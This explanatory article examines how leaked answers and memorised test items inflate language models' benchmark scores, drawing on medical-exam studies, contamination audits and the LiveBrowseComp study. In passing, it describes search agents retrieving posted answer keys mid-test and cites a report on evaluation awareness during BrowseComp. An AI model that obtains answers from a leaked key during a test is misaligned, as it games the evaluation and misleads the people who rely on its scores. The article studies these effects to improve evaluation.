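| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 (3%) | 88.9% | 0.5 point |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 (3%) | 97.1% | 0.2 point |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 (2%) | 100% | 1.7 points |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 (1%) | 73.9% | 0.4 point |

MedMCQA accounts for 507 of the 618 leaked questions. Its questions are reproduced on exam-preparation sites that are easy to search. MedQA is two years older and leaked far less, so age alone doesn't explain MedMCQA's high rate. Wang and colleagues left out the shorter half of the questions in both MedMCQA and MMLU because those tend to need only recall. The leakage rates on the complete sets could therefore be different.

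On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12.2 points, of which leaked answers can explain at most 0.7 point. Only 23 of the 2,450 questions leaked, and the agent answered 17 of them correctly, so the inflation would be 0.7 point if all 17 correct answers had depended on the leak. On MedQA, the agent did so well without the web that leaked answers could have corrected few mistakes.

MedMCQA is the one set where leaks probably made a large difference, and there the size depends heavily on what the agent would have done without them. Search raised the score by 14.9 points in all. The estimate of 5.4 points assumes that ordinary research would have added nothing on the leaked questions, which seems too pessimistic, given how much search helped on MedXpertQA, where hardly anything leaked. One alternative is to use the agent's accuracy on 934 other questions, for which it had search and met an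 address that looked connected with a test, but never found the question's wording or the answer. It got 84.4% of those right. The inflation is then

24.3% × (94.9 − 84.4) ≈ 2.5 points

This may be too optimistic. For 115 other questions, the agent found the exact wording but no answer, and it got only 61.7% of them right, probably because they were harder. For 183 of the 507 leaked questions, the agent also found the wording without the answer at some point in the run. If, without finding the answers, it would have got 61.7% of those 183 right and 84.4% of the other 324, the inflation comes to about 4.5 points.

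Leaked answers probably accounted for between a sixth and a little over a third of the score gain from search on MedMCQA. These figures are not strict limits, because the inflation would be above 5.4 points if the leaked questions were harder than all of the comparison groups. Rerunning the 507 questions with the pages containing leaked answers blocked would narrow the range considerably.

### Where "up to 4%" comes from

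Wang and colleagues say in their summary that search-time contamination can inflate performance "by up to 4%". This matches the difference between two scores on HLE. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 questions for which no retrieved address matched the researchers' list of suspicious patterns. That difference of 4.05 points is the largest on any of the six sets.

But leaked answers can't have raised the HLE score much. The other 72 questions had at least one matching address, and the agent retrieved the answer in only three of them. Even if it would have got all three wrong on its own, retrieval added at most 2.0 points (3 out of 149). Without them, its score is 34 out of 146, or 23.3%, which is 1.5 points below the reported score.

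The rest of the 4 points comes from questions with a matching address but no leaked answer. The agent did somewhat better on those than on questions with no match. But the address patterns also match unrelated pages, and the groups are small, so the difference may have nothing to do with contamination.

The same subtraction gives an implausible result on MedMCQA, the benchmark with the most leaked answers. The agent scored 87.34% overall and 90.24% on the questions with no matching address, which would mean that contamination lowered its score by 2.9 points. "Up to 4%" is too high for HLE, where the gain can be at most 2.0 points, and it may be too low for MedMCQA.

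### Planting the answer on purpose

In an ordinary test, the evaluator can't control which answers have leaked. Luo and Peng created their own leaks so they could give the same model the same question with and without a leaked answer. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia passages, and three small open models that searched a fixed collection of passages.

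Each model answered 135 questions under three conditions. In the first, the collection held only the passages that the benchmark provides. In the second, Luo and Peng added a source with a short sentence stating the correct answer. In the third, the added sentence had the same form but gave a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length. They repeated each condition with four ways of presenting the search results, so each model gave 540 answers per condition.

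| Model | Nothing planted | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 18 points when Luo and Peng planted the correct answer. One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Without a planted answer, the model named Resnais and two other people. It gave Alain Robbe-Grillet when the correct answer was planted, and when Luo and Peng planted a different name, it gave that name.

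Putting a wrong answer in the same position as the correct one lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points, so the models were following the content of the sentence. Gains from correct answers alone would not have shown this, because an extra source might help a model for some other reason, such as by drawing its attention to the right passage. An error in a flashcard site's answer key could therefore lower a chatbot's score.

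Even with planted answers, the models missed between 16% and 29% of the questions. It would therefore be wrong to assume in the inflation formula that accuracy with the leak is 100%.

The largest model gained the least because it had fewer wrong answers to correct. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points when nothing was planted. When the correct answers were available, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. A leak equally available to two systems can therefore hide a real difference in their ability.

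Luo and Peng's experiment is best taken as strong evidence that supplying an answer changes the reply, on questions where difficulty can't explain the change. They don't offer the 11 to 18 points as an estimate of the effect on the web. Their models are much weaker than current chatbots, the questions that qualified for the test tended to have short answers, and every question had a planted answer, whereas most questions in a real run have no detected leak.

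### One exam, three search systems

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. The agents' full search logs aren't available, so the researchers compared each question with the pages the agent had visited, then checked by hand whether a page contained the question and its answer.

Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the answer for 60 of the 100 questions. Step Deep Research did so for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none. On the full set, the rate for Tongyi's agent was about 3%. How often posted answers are found can therefore depend more on the agent than on the benchmark.

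The 60% leakage rate added very few marks to Gemini's score, which was 99% with search and 97% without it. If Gemini would have got 97% of the leaked questions right anyway, leakage inflated its score by at most 60% × 3 points, or 1.8 points. Leakage adds little when the system already knows the material or has memorised the answer key. On a harder exam, the same leakage rate could raise scores a great deal.

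Han and colleagues found earlier that agents built on Gemini almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, but this doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result. Han and colleagues looked for copies only on that site, while Wang and colleagues counted any page with the question and answer. Wang and colleagues also tested a newer product, on an exam that students' websites reproduce widely.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's rate is lower because its search system favours Chinese-language pages, so it finds fewer copies of English exams. Valyu appears to search selected professional sources that don't host flashcards, such as the biomedical research database PubMed. The sample of 100 questions is small, though, and a system with a true leak rate of 3% would produce zero leaks in it about one time in twenty.

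To test their explanation of why Valyu found nothing on MedQA, they gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from the abstracts of research articles in PubMed. Most of these questions leaked, because PubMed is the collection Valyu searches. The main text of their paper gives the rate as 78%, while the appendix counts 65 of the 100 questions, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

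It is less clear that all of those cases should count as leaks. PubMedQA asks research questions that can be answered yes, no or maybe, and it usually supplies the relevant abstract with each question. An agent that finds the abstract by searching has found evidence the test normally provides, which is very different from copying the answer letter from a flashcard.

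## Did chatbots with search do better on real medical exams?

Researchers have often used medical exams to compare chatbots with and without search. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web, while GPT-4 was also available without search. If finding posted answers raised scores a lot, Bing should have beaten GPT-4 on exams whose answers were online. In the studies below, it never beat GPT-4 by a clear margin, and it sometimes scored lower.

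Microsoft and OpenAI have since replaced the chatbots tested in these studies, and none of the studies was designed to measure leaked answers. How much we can learn about leaks from each one depends on whether its questions or answer key were online, whether the researchers checked this, and how the systems differed apart from search.

### Bing against GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-3.5, in the table, is the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. It had no search.

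| Questions | Bing | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Online before the test? | Did the researchers check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp licensing exam (95) | 76% | 76% | 67% | Probably not | No check described |
| German state exam (630) | 86.0% | 88.1% | 65.7% | Yes, on a study platform | No check described |
| Australian practice questions (50) | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.0% | Yes, on the official site | No check described |
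| Physiology cases (77) | 2.15 of 4 | Not tested | 3.19 of 4 | Probably not | No check described |

Medical students at the University of Antwerp must pass a multiple-choice exam to qualify as doctors. In June 2023, Morreel, Verhoeven and Mathysen gave the 2021 exam to six chatbots for their paper *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2024). They left out seven questions that had images or tables or covered purely local theories, and machine-translated the other 95 into English. Despite the paper's title, Bing and GPT-4 tied at 76% (72 correct answers). Claude+ and GPT-3.5 got 67%, Claude Instant 63%, and Google's Bard 61%, which was also the students' average.

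Morreel and colleagues prefer Bing because it gave fewer wrong answers. Their text gives 25 wrong answers for GPT-4 and 13 for Bing, but their results table lists 18 for GPT-4, which is the figure that adds up. But Bing left more questions without a usable answer, 10 against GPT-4's 5. Neither a wrong answer nor a missing one earns a mark, although a doctor might well prefer a chatbot that gives no answer to one that gives a wrong answer.

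The researchers say the questions weren't online, which is plausible because the university reuses them and won't publish them. Even if a student had posted a Dutch copy, a search for the English translation would probably have missed it. The tie is therefore weak evidence about the effect of leaked answers. It suggests that ordinary web research didn't help Bing much, though with only 95 questions the true difference could be ten points in either direction. Some of Bing's mistakes had little to do with missing information. In one question, a pregnant woman asks about a flu vaccine in August, when it usually isn't available yet in Europe. Bing overlooked the month and recommended having it immediately.

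The German exam is a better test for an effect of leaks, because its questions were already on a website. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, Roos, Kasapovic and colleagues (2023) gave the chatbots 630 questions from the spring and autumn exams of 2022. The questions came from Amboss, a learning platform for medical students, and the chatbots answered them in German in June 2023. Students had averaged 74.6%. GPT-4 scored 2.1 points higher than Bing, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

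GPT-4's lead came entirely from 60 questions with images or other media, which neither system could see. Subtracting the published totals gives 40 correct answers on these for GPT-4 and 25 for Bing. On the text-only questions, Bing led 517 to 515. Roos and colleagues report 590 text-only questions, but their percentages and their counts for each exam fit 570.

By their account, GPT-4's training data ended around September 2021, so it can't have memorised exam questions from 2022 unless the examiners reused old ones. Bing could in principle have looked them up, but its net advantage on the text-only questions was probably less than 4 points, based on the ordinary margin of error for 570 questions.

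That result has two possible explanations. Bing may rarely have found the answers, or it may have gained marks by finding some but lost about as many because of Microsoft's changes to the model. Roos and colleagues don't report which pages Bing opened or whether it could read the question pages on Amboss. They also accessed the two systems differently, using OpenAI's own programming interface for GPT-4 and a third-party software library for Bing.

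Bing scored 7 percentage points lower than GPT-4 on questions from a public website. Kleinig, Gao and Bacchi (2023), in a letter titled *This too shall pass*, used all 50 practice questions that the Australian Medical Council had published for its licensing exam. They ran the set three times on each chatbot in March 2023. Much of the gap came from questions Bing didn't answer. It answered 138 of 150 over the three runs, while GPT-4 answered 147. On the questions they answered, Bing got 78% right and GPT-4 got 81%.

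Kleinig and colleagues entered the answers on the council's website, which graded them. That isn't the same as a page listing the correct answers, and they don't say whether Bing could have found one elsewhere. Bing gave the same answer in all three runs to only 33 of the 50 questions, against 46 for GPT-4. It evidently wasn't copying most of its answers from a key each time, although unanswered questions explain some of the variation. Search was also not the only difference between the two chatbots, since Kleinig and colleagues point out that Microsoft had fine-tuned Bing separately, giving the model further training of its own.

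Bing came last on the physiology cases, which weren't a licensing exam. In *Performance of Large Language Models (ChatGPT, Bing Search, and Google Bard)*, Dhanvijay, Pinjar and colleagues (2023) report that two physiologists wrote 77 cases for the study and two others checked them. Two raters scored the chatbots' written answers from 0 to 4. Bard averaged 2.91, behind GPT-3.5.

Since the cases were new, there was presumably no answer key online for Bing to find. Its low score is still odd, because it ran on a newer model than GPT-3.5. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the scale measures how fully an answer connects ideas, and a short correct answer can score badly. The researchers had set Bing to its "precise" mode, which may have made its answers shorter. Dhanvijay and colleagues suggest differences in training as a cause and don't discuss search.

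In all three studies that included both systems, Bing did not beat GPT-4 overall. This is evidence against a large advantage from search on medical exams in 2023, at least as Microsoft had built it into Bing. The studies can't rule out an effect from leaked answers, because none of the researchers reported what Bing had retrieved. Comparing Bing with GPT-3.5 can mislead readers about the benefit of search. On the German exam, Bing beat GPT-3.5 by 20 points, but GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 22 points without search.

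### How far sample questions predict the live exam

The organisations that run the US Medical Licensing Examination keep its live questions secret, so outside researchers can't give them to a chatbot. News reports in January 2023 nevertheless announced that ChatGPT had passed the exam. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, examined that claim in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (2023).

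The researchers gave GPT-3.5 all 377 sample questions from the exam's website, three times each. The exam has three stages, called Steps. GPT-3.5 scored 61–64% on Step 1, 68–72% on the knowledge test in Step 2, and 58–64% on Step 3. Candidates typically need about 60% to pass.

Those scores are only roughly comparable with the pass mark. A live exam has about 280 questions in Step 1, 318 in Step 2 and 503 in Step 3, while the sample sets have 120, 120 and 137. The examiners build each live version to detailed rules about content and difficulty, then adjust the scores statistically so that a given score means the same on every version. They control the difficulty of the sample sets less strictly. The samples for Steps 1 and 2 were about as hard as the real exam, but those for Step 3 were noticeably easier.

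Yaneva and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5's scores were consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2. They thought it would probably have scored below 60% on a real Step 3 in at least two of the three runs. Step 3 also includes an interactive simulation of patient care, which they didn't test. Even on Steps 1 and 2, GPT-3.5 scored well below the typical candidate from an accredited US medical school.

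They found two other problems that affect the comparisons with Bing. GPT-3.5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 76 of the 377 questions, or 20%, so a gap of a few points between two chatbots that each took a test once may be due to chance. Scores also depend on how missing answers are counted. An earlier team had reported 55.1% on Step 1 after leaving out responses that didn't settle on an option. Counting those as wrong, as the real exam does, lowered the score to 36.1%.

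Yaneva and colleagues also point out that MedQA, which researchers often present as a set of US licensing questions, includes only some official samples. Most of its questions came from exam-preparation sites and imitate the real ones. These imitations may be easier or harder than the questions on the live exam, so a MedQA score can't be read as a licensing exam score even if nothing has leaked.

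GPT-3.5 couldn't have learned the answers to the official samples, because it had no search and the questions became public in 2022, after OpenAI had trained it. A chatbot with search may be able to find the samples and their answer key, but it can't find the secret questions on the live exam. Any marks it got from the key would therefore disappear there, in addition to any effect of the differences in difficulty that Yaneva and colleagues describe.

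### Newer chatbots on public questions

A study in *JMIR AI* leaves this possibility open. *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination* (El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of five chatbots between 10 February and 5 March 2025. It used 119 of the 120 official Step 1 sample questions, in a version dated January 2024, and left out one that needed a sound recording.

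| Chatbot | All 119 questions | 96 text-only questions | 23 questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Copilot | 84.9% | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 91.7% | 52.2% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 79.8% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.3% | 89.6% | 0% |

Most of the spread in scores comes from the questions with images. DeepSeek couldn't interpret the images, and on the text-only questions the differences among the five chatbots aren't statistically significant. The questions and the official key had been online for about a year. El Natour and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen the questions in training, but they don't mention that a chatbot could have looked up the answers during the test. They say they used basic features and no plug-ins, but a chatbot can have search built in, so search may still have been on.

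El Natour and colleagues also asked each chatbot "Are you sure?" twice after every answer. Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, changed six wrong answers to correct ones and no correct answers to wrong ones, which raised its score from 84.9% to 89.9%. They describe this as self-correction, but Copilot may instead have searched again and found better information, or even the answer key. Its search logs could have shown whether it did.

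*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* is clearer about its settings. Researchers tested GPT-4 on 191 public sample questions for the UK licensing exam in 2023 and again later, with web browsing enabled. They wanted to track GPT-4 over time, so they compared its scores on two dates rather than with and without search. A change in the score could therefore come from a change in the model or from new pages for it to find.

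Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions*, combined 41 studies of biomedical questions, some of them from licensing exams. For OpenAI models new enough to browse, the likelihood that the answers could be found online explained no more than 3% of the variation in scores, while the model version explained about 55%. They say their results suggest that open-access content didn't affect the findings.

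The evidence is weaker than it sounds. When a study didn't say whether its questions were online, Cheverko and colleagues inferred this from the source, assuming, for instance, that questions written at a university were less likely to be online than those in a free question bank. More importantly, models that could browse may not have done so during the tests. If most runs didn't use search, the analysis would find little effect even if an online answer key would have helped a model that searched. Differences between question sets could also hide a score inflation of one or two points. Cheverko and colleagues ask future authors to state whether their questions were accessible online, which would remove some of the guesswork. Reporting whether the chatbot searched would be just as useful.

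### The same model with search on and off

Testing the same model with and without search removes most of the differences that make the Bing studies hard to interpret. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of published studies, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.1% without search and 81.5% with it on gastroenterology board questions, which test specialists rather than new doctors.

The review also reports a score of 62.4% for ChatGPT-4 without search, 19.1 points below DeepSeek's 81.5% with search. Search accounts for only 4.4 points of that gap, because DeepSeek was already 14.7 points ahead with its own search off.

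Those 4.4 points may still reflect both ordinary research and leaked answers. An unpublished exam would separate the two much better, because with no answer key online, any gain from search has to come from ordinary research. The Antwerp questions might still be suitable, although Morreel and colleagues have already entered them into six commercial chatbots. *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* used newly written questions, which avoid the risk of earlier exposure.

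Researchers could then give the same model a public exam of similar difficulty, again with search on and off. Suppose search added 2 points on the unpublished exam and 5 on the public one. The extra 3 points would be a rough estimate of how much the posted answers helped, provided that ordinary research helped equally on both exams.

The exam would also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Even a complete answer key could raise those scores by at most 2.8 to 4.4 points.

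## Do chatbots without search already hold the answers in memory?

Running the same model with search on and off shows how much search adds to what the model has in memory. If the model learned the posted answers in training, its score with search off is too high, so search seems to add less than it does.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answers to 20 of them are on the web. Without search, a model that wasn't trained on those answers gets 60% right, both on those 20 questions and on the other 80. With search, it finds and correctly copies all 20 answers, and its score on the other 80 stays the same.

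| Posted answers the model learned in training | Score with search off | Score with search on | Measured gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| 10 of the 20 | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| All 20 | 68 | 68 | 0 |

The score with search on is 8 points too high in every row, but the comparison shows the full 8 points only in the first row. Likewise, if one chatbot looks up the 20 answers and another has memorised them, both score 68, more than an equally able chatbot that has done neither would score.

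Similar scores with and without search are ambiguous. Perplexity's agents scored about the same on GPQA either way, which could mean that the models knew the science or that they had memorised some of the answer key.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for shared n-grams, the runs of consecutive words or tokens that the WebGPT team used to filter web pages in 2021. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a recent version of this check. Its developers split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, then searched every training document for eight-token runs from the questions. They gave rare runs more weight and required closer matches for short items. They then removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they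 report results.

They found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of their data. Even that small share of documents could contain many of the test questions. In a collection of ten million documents, 0.026% is 2,600 documents, enough to hold every question in the public HLE set.

Some matches are also harmless. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks in samples of four training collections. On nine benchmarks, under 0.3% of items matched in every sample. MMLU was one of the three exceptions, but its matches came from background passages that also appear in ordinary educational text and didn't give away the answers.

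The length of the run matters too, because a short run produces more false alarms and a long one misses more copies with small changes. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that two well-known audits, including one of GPT-3's training data, used different lengths and cleaned up the text differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. A bigger obstacle for outsiders is that most developers don't publish their training data.

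### Reworded questions

This kind of search misses reworded questions, as WebGPT's filter would have. A website might introduce the vegan patient with "For the past eight years, a woman of 30 has avoided all animal products and taken no vitamins", followed by the same symptoms in other words and the answer "B12". This version shares no run of eight words with the original, but a model trained on it could still learn the answer.

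The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search won't find paraphrased or translated items. Arena found that a more flexible check also misses such items. That check compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

Training on reworded copies of some test questions may also improve a model's answers to the others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes gains that spread from the duplicated questions to others in the same benchmark, but not to related benchmarks. Counting only the leaked questions would understate such an effect, because the model also gets better at the remaining questions without becoming much better at the subject.

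In July 2026, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that reworded GPQA questions had got into the training data of their model, Soofi S. They had made practice questions by paraphrasing the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, using software that chose files by their labels. GPQA has no training portion, but its test set is a single file on Hugging Face with the site's default label, "train". The practice set therefore included paraphrased GPQA questions, some of them from GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German.

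The team didn't notice the contamination during training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, without a jump when the contaminated data came in. Over the same period, its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose by 18.3 points, so the rise on GPQA didn't stand out. People outside the team found the problem shortly after the release by reading the practice set, which they could do only because the team had published it.

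The rise of 11.1 points equals about 22 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Some of it was probably real improvement. Training a second copy of the model without the GPQA items would have shown how much, but that would have taken a lot of computing time (the original run took about 253,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips).

Droste and colleagues withdrew their GPQA scores and now check each file against the benchmark's original publication, which fixes the cause. They also now screen their final training data for n-gram overlap with the tests, but the overlap screen would probably have missed these questions because they were paraphrases.

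### Testing the model instead of the data

When the training data is secret, outsiders can check for leaked benchmark questions only by testing the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) mentions several older ways to do this, including writing a fresh replica of a benchmark and seeing whether scores drop. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 imitation of the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the old problems than on the new ones may have seen the old ones in training.

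Another method is to give the model the start of a question and ask for the rest. The Decoder reports an experiment that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Qwen reproduced the remaining 40% for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so for 3.8%. On a set released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The newer set matters because a model might complete a predictable question without having been trained on it.

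Another test uses the order of the questions. *Excess Separability* explains that a model that wasn't trained on the test file should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If it does, it was trained on the file. This is a proper statistical test, but it misses questions that appeared in the training data reworded or one at a time.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a continuation test on a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. The researchers gave the model a few solved examples followed by one test question. Evaluation software normally stops the model once it has answered, but they let it keep writing up to a fixed length. Any base model will then make up more questions in the same format, but a model that learned the test file may write out the real ones, even though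 it was shown no part of them.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which the Chinese company Baidu released on 5 November 2026, repeatedly reproduced text from benchmarks. After answering an algebra question from MMLU, it wrote the next three questions in the test in the correct order, with their options and answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it wrote 15 more questions, 14 of which matched the test completely. On HumanEval, it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original file.

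The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out its full wording, every option and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and option order, but accepted no paraphrases. They also did not count the question they had asked or the solved examples.

Even this rule can produce false alarms. WinoGrande, a common-sense test, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. All four models in the study "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but the researchers don't treat this as evidence of contamination.

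### One model's memory of 20 test sets

The other three models were base models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. The table shows the results for the five of the 20 sets that are closest to school and university exams. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Set | Leaked, ERNIE | Leaked, highest of the other three | ERNIE's score | Its score with leaked questions marked wrong | Its score on the other questions only |
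|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 5.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% |
| GPQA (448 questions) | 34.6% | 0% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | 86.9% | 80.6% | about 86.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 0.4% | 0% | 75.4% | 75.0% | about 75.3% |

ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over all 20 sets, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, mostly because it had memorised much of HumanEval. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points and Tencent's lost 1.3.

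Marking every leaked question wrong is a very harsh correction because it assumes the model would have got none of them right on its own. It cuts ERNIE's OpenBookQA score to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Yet ERNIE got 97.3% of the unleaked OpenBookQA questions right, and the other three models, which had no leaked questions, scored between 88% and 96%. The leak probably added only a few points to ERNIE's score on this set, far fewer than the 84 that the correction removes.

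A large effect is easier to detect on GPQA, because it is hard enough for memorised answers to raise a score substantially. ERNIE got 118 of its 155 leaked questions right (76%), but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set, so ERNIE was about as good as they were except on the questions it had memorised. If it would have got 50% of the leaked questions right without having seen them, memory inflated its overall score by about 9 points. By comparison, the copies that Perplexity's agents found while taking GPQA probably added less than a point to their scores.

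The 9 points could be too high if ERNIE memorised the easier questions more readily. They could also be too low, because the test detects only what the model writes out, and the other 293 questions may also have been in the training data. ERNIE also missed 37 questions whose answers it had written out in the continuation runs, so it doesn't always give a memorised answer when asked the question directly.

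The researchers note that a low leakage rate doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Their settings also make it hard to compare leakage rates across benchmarks. They let the models write up to 4,096 tokens after each GPQA prompt but only 256 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, enough for two or three short questions but often too few for one long one. ERNIE may therefore have memorized more of MMLU than the 6.9% it wrote out.

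### From base models to chatbots

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the model at the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. A chatbot built on it would go through further training, which might change how much it remembers or how readily it reproduces what it remembers. The continuation test is hard to use on chatbots because most stop after answering, and users of a commercial service usually can't prevent that.

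Other detectors do poorly on models that have had further training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It concludes that additional reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and gets rewards for good answers, makes that exposure harder to detect. One detector's score, on a scale where 50% is chance, fell from 55.8% to 52.9% after the reinforcement learning, while another's rose from 52.8% to 54.7%. Both were barely better than chance even before the extra training, which seems the more serious problem.

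There is direct evidence that commercial models remember test material, though it comes from a programming benchmark rather than an exam. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company checked could reproduce reference solutions or exact problem details for some of the benchmark's tasks. The company also found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

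Exam questions appear on far more websites, so they are probably in the same training data too. But the four base models differ greatly. In the continuation test, DeepSeek's and Tencent's models reproduced no complete GPQA questions and almost no MMLU questions, so one can't assume that every chatbot without search has memorised as much as ERNIE.

### Answering BrowseComp without a browser

Chatbots can answer some questions from memory even on BrowseComp, the benchmark where memory should help least. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tested models on it without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of the questions from memory, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%.

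These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax's average over the four attempts could have been as low as 11%, if it solved each of those questions only once. Its score with search, 60.4%, is an average over four attempts, so subtracting the no-search figure of 44.5% from it would make search look far less useful than it was. When scores are counted the same way in both conditions, search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

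On HLE, search made less difference. Without tools, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 solved 50.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, and search added only 8.0 points.

This doesn't show that the models had learned an answer key, because BrowseComp asks about real people, places and events, and a model with very broad knowledge may recognise an answer from the clues. The researchers call this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and distinguish it from contamination. But both affect measurements of how much search helps, because both raise the score with search off.

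To test their claim, mentioned earlier, that agents mostly use search to confirm answers they already have, the researchers let agents search a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answer. The average score fell from 26.1% with no search to 6.2%, and MiniMax's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers think the agents already had the right answer but lost it when search failed to confirm it.

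The difference in instructions may also explain the result. In the run without tools, the prompt told the models to commit to an answer and make their best guess when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to gather evidence from several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt may sensibly drop a guess if it finds no support for it. The library also contained documents that looked relevant but weren't, which could lead an agent to a wrong answer. The experiment is good evidence that fruitless searching can make an agent abandon a correct answer, but weaker evidence about what agents do when the web contains what they need.

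The researchers also found that more than half of the agents' queries started from an idea in the model's own reasoning instead of something it had retrieved. This fits their view, but a person working on a hard question also searches to check hunches, most of which turn out to be wrong.

### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers then wrote a set of 335 new questions, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the set, such as the release of a little-known film or the disclosure of a software flaw. They left out major news because later rounds of training might have covered it. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

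With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table gives a wider range, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6.

They attribute the fall to the loss of memory, but something else was probably involved too. Memory loss alone should have lowered scores most for the models that solved the most BrowseComp questions from memory. In the version they used for the blocked-evidence test, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory and Kimi-K2.5 solved 19.7%, yet their scores with search fell by almost the same amount, 32.4 and 30.1 points. GLM 5.1 solved about half as many from memory as MiniMax, and its score fell slightly further, by 34.1 points. These are only a few models, and the memory figures count a question as solved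 if any of four tries succeeded.

Harder questions are an obvious possible explanation, but the new set is probably not much harder for people. The researchers asked people who hadn't written any of the questions to try both sets, with at least two hours on a question before they could give up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is weaker evidence about difficulty for agents, which all used a single search service in these tests. An old fact may appear on many pages, while a minor film from last month may appear on only one, which the service may not have indexed yet. The researchers acknowledge that another search service might give different results.

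Apart from memory, answers posted online may also have raised BrowseComp scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that agents can come across pages that give the benchmark's answers. LiveBrowseComp is new and has no such pages yet, so they may account for some of the 28.6 points.

The scores below 2% are easier to interpret than the fall. When a model scores near zero without search, memory can hide very little of what search adds. A new question set therefore avoids the problem in the last row of the first table, but only until its questions and answers enter the next round of training data.

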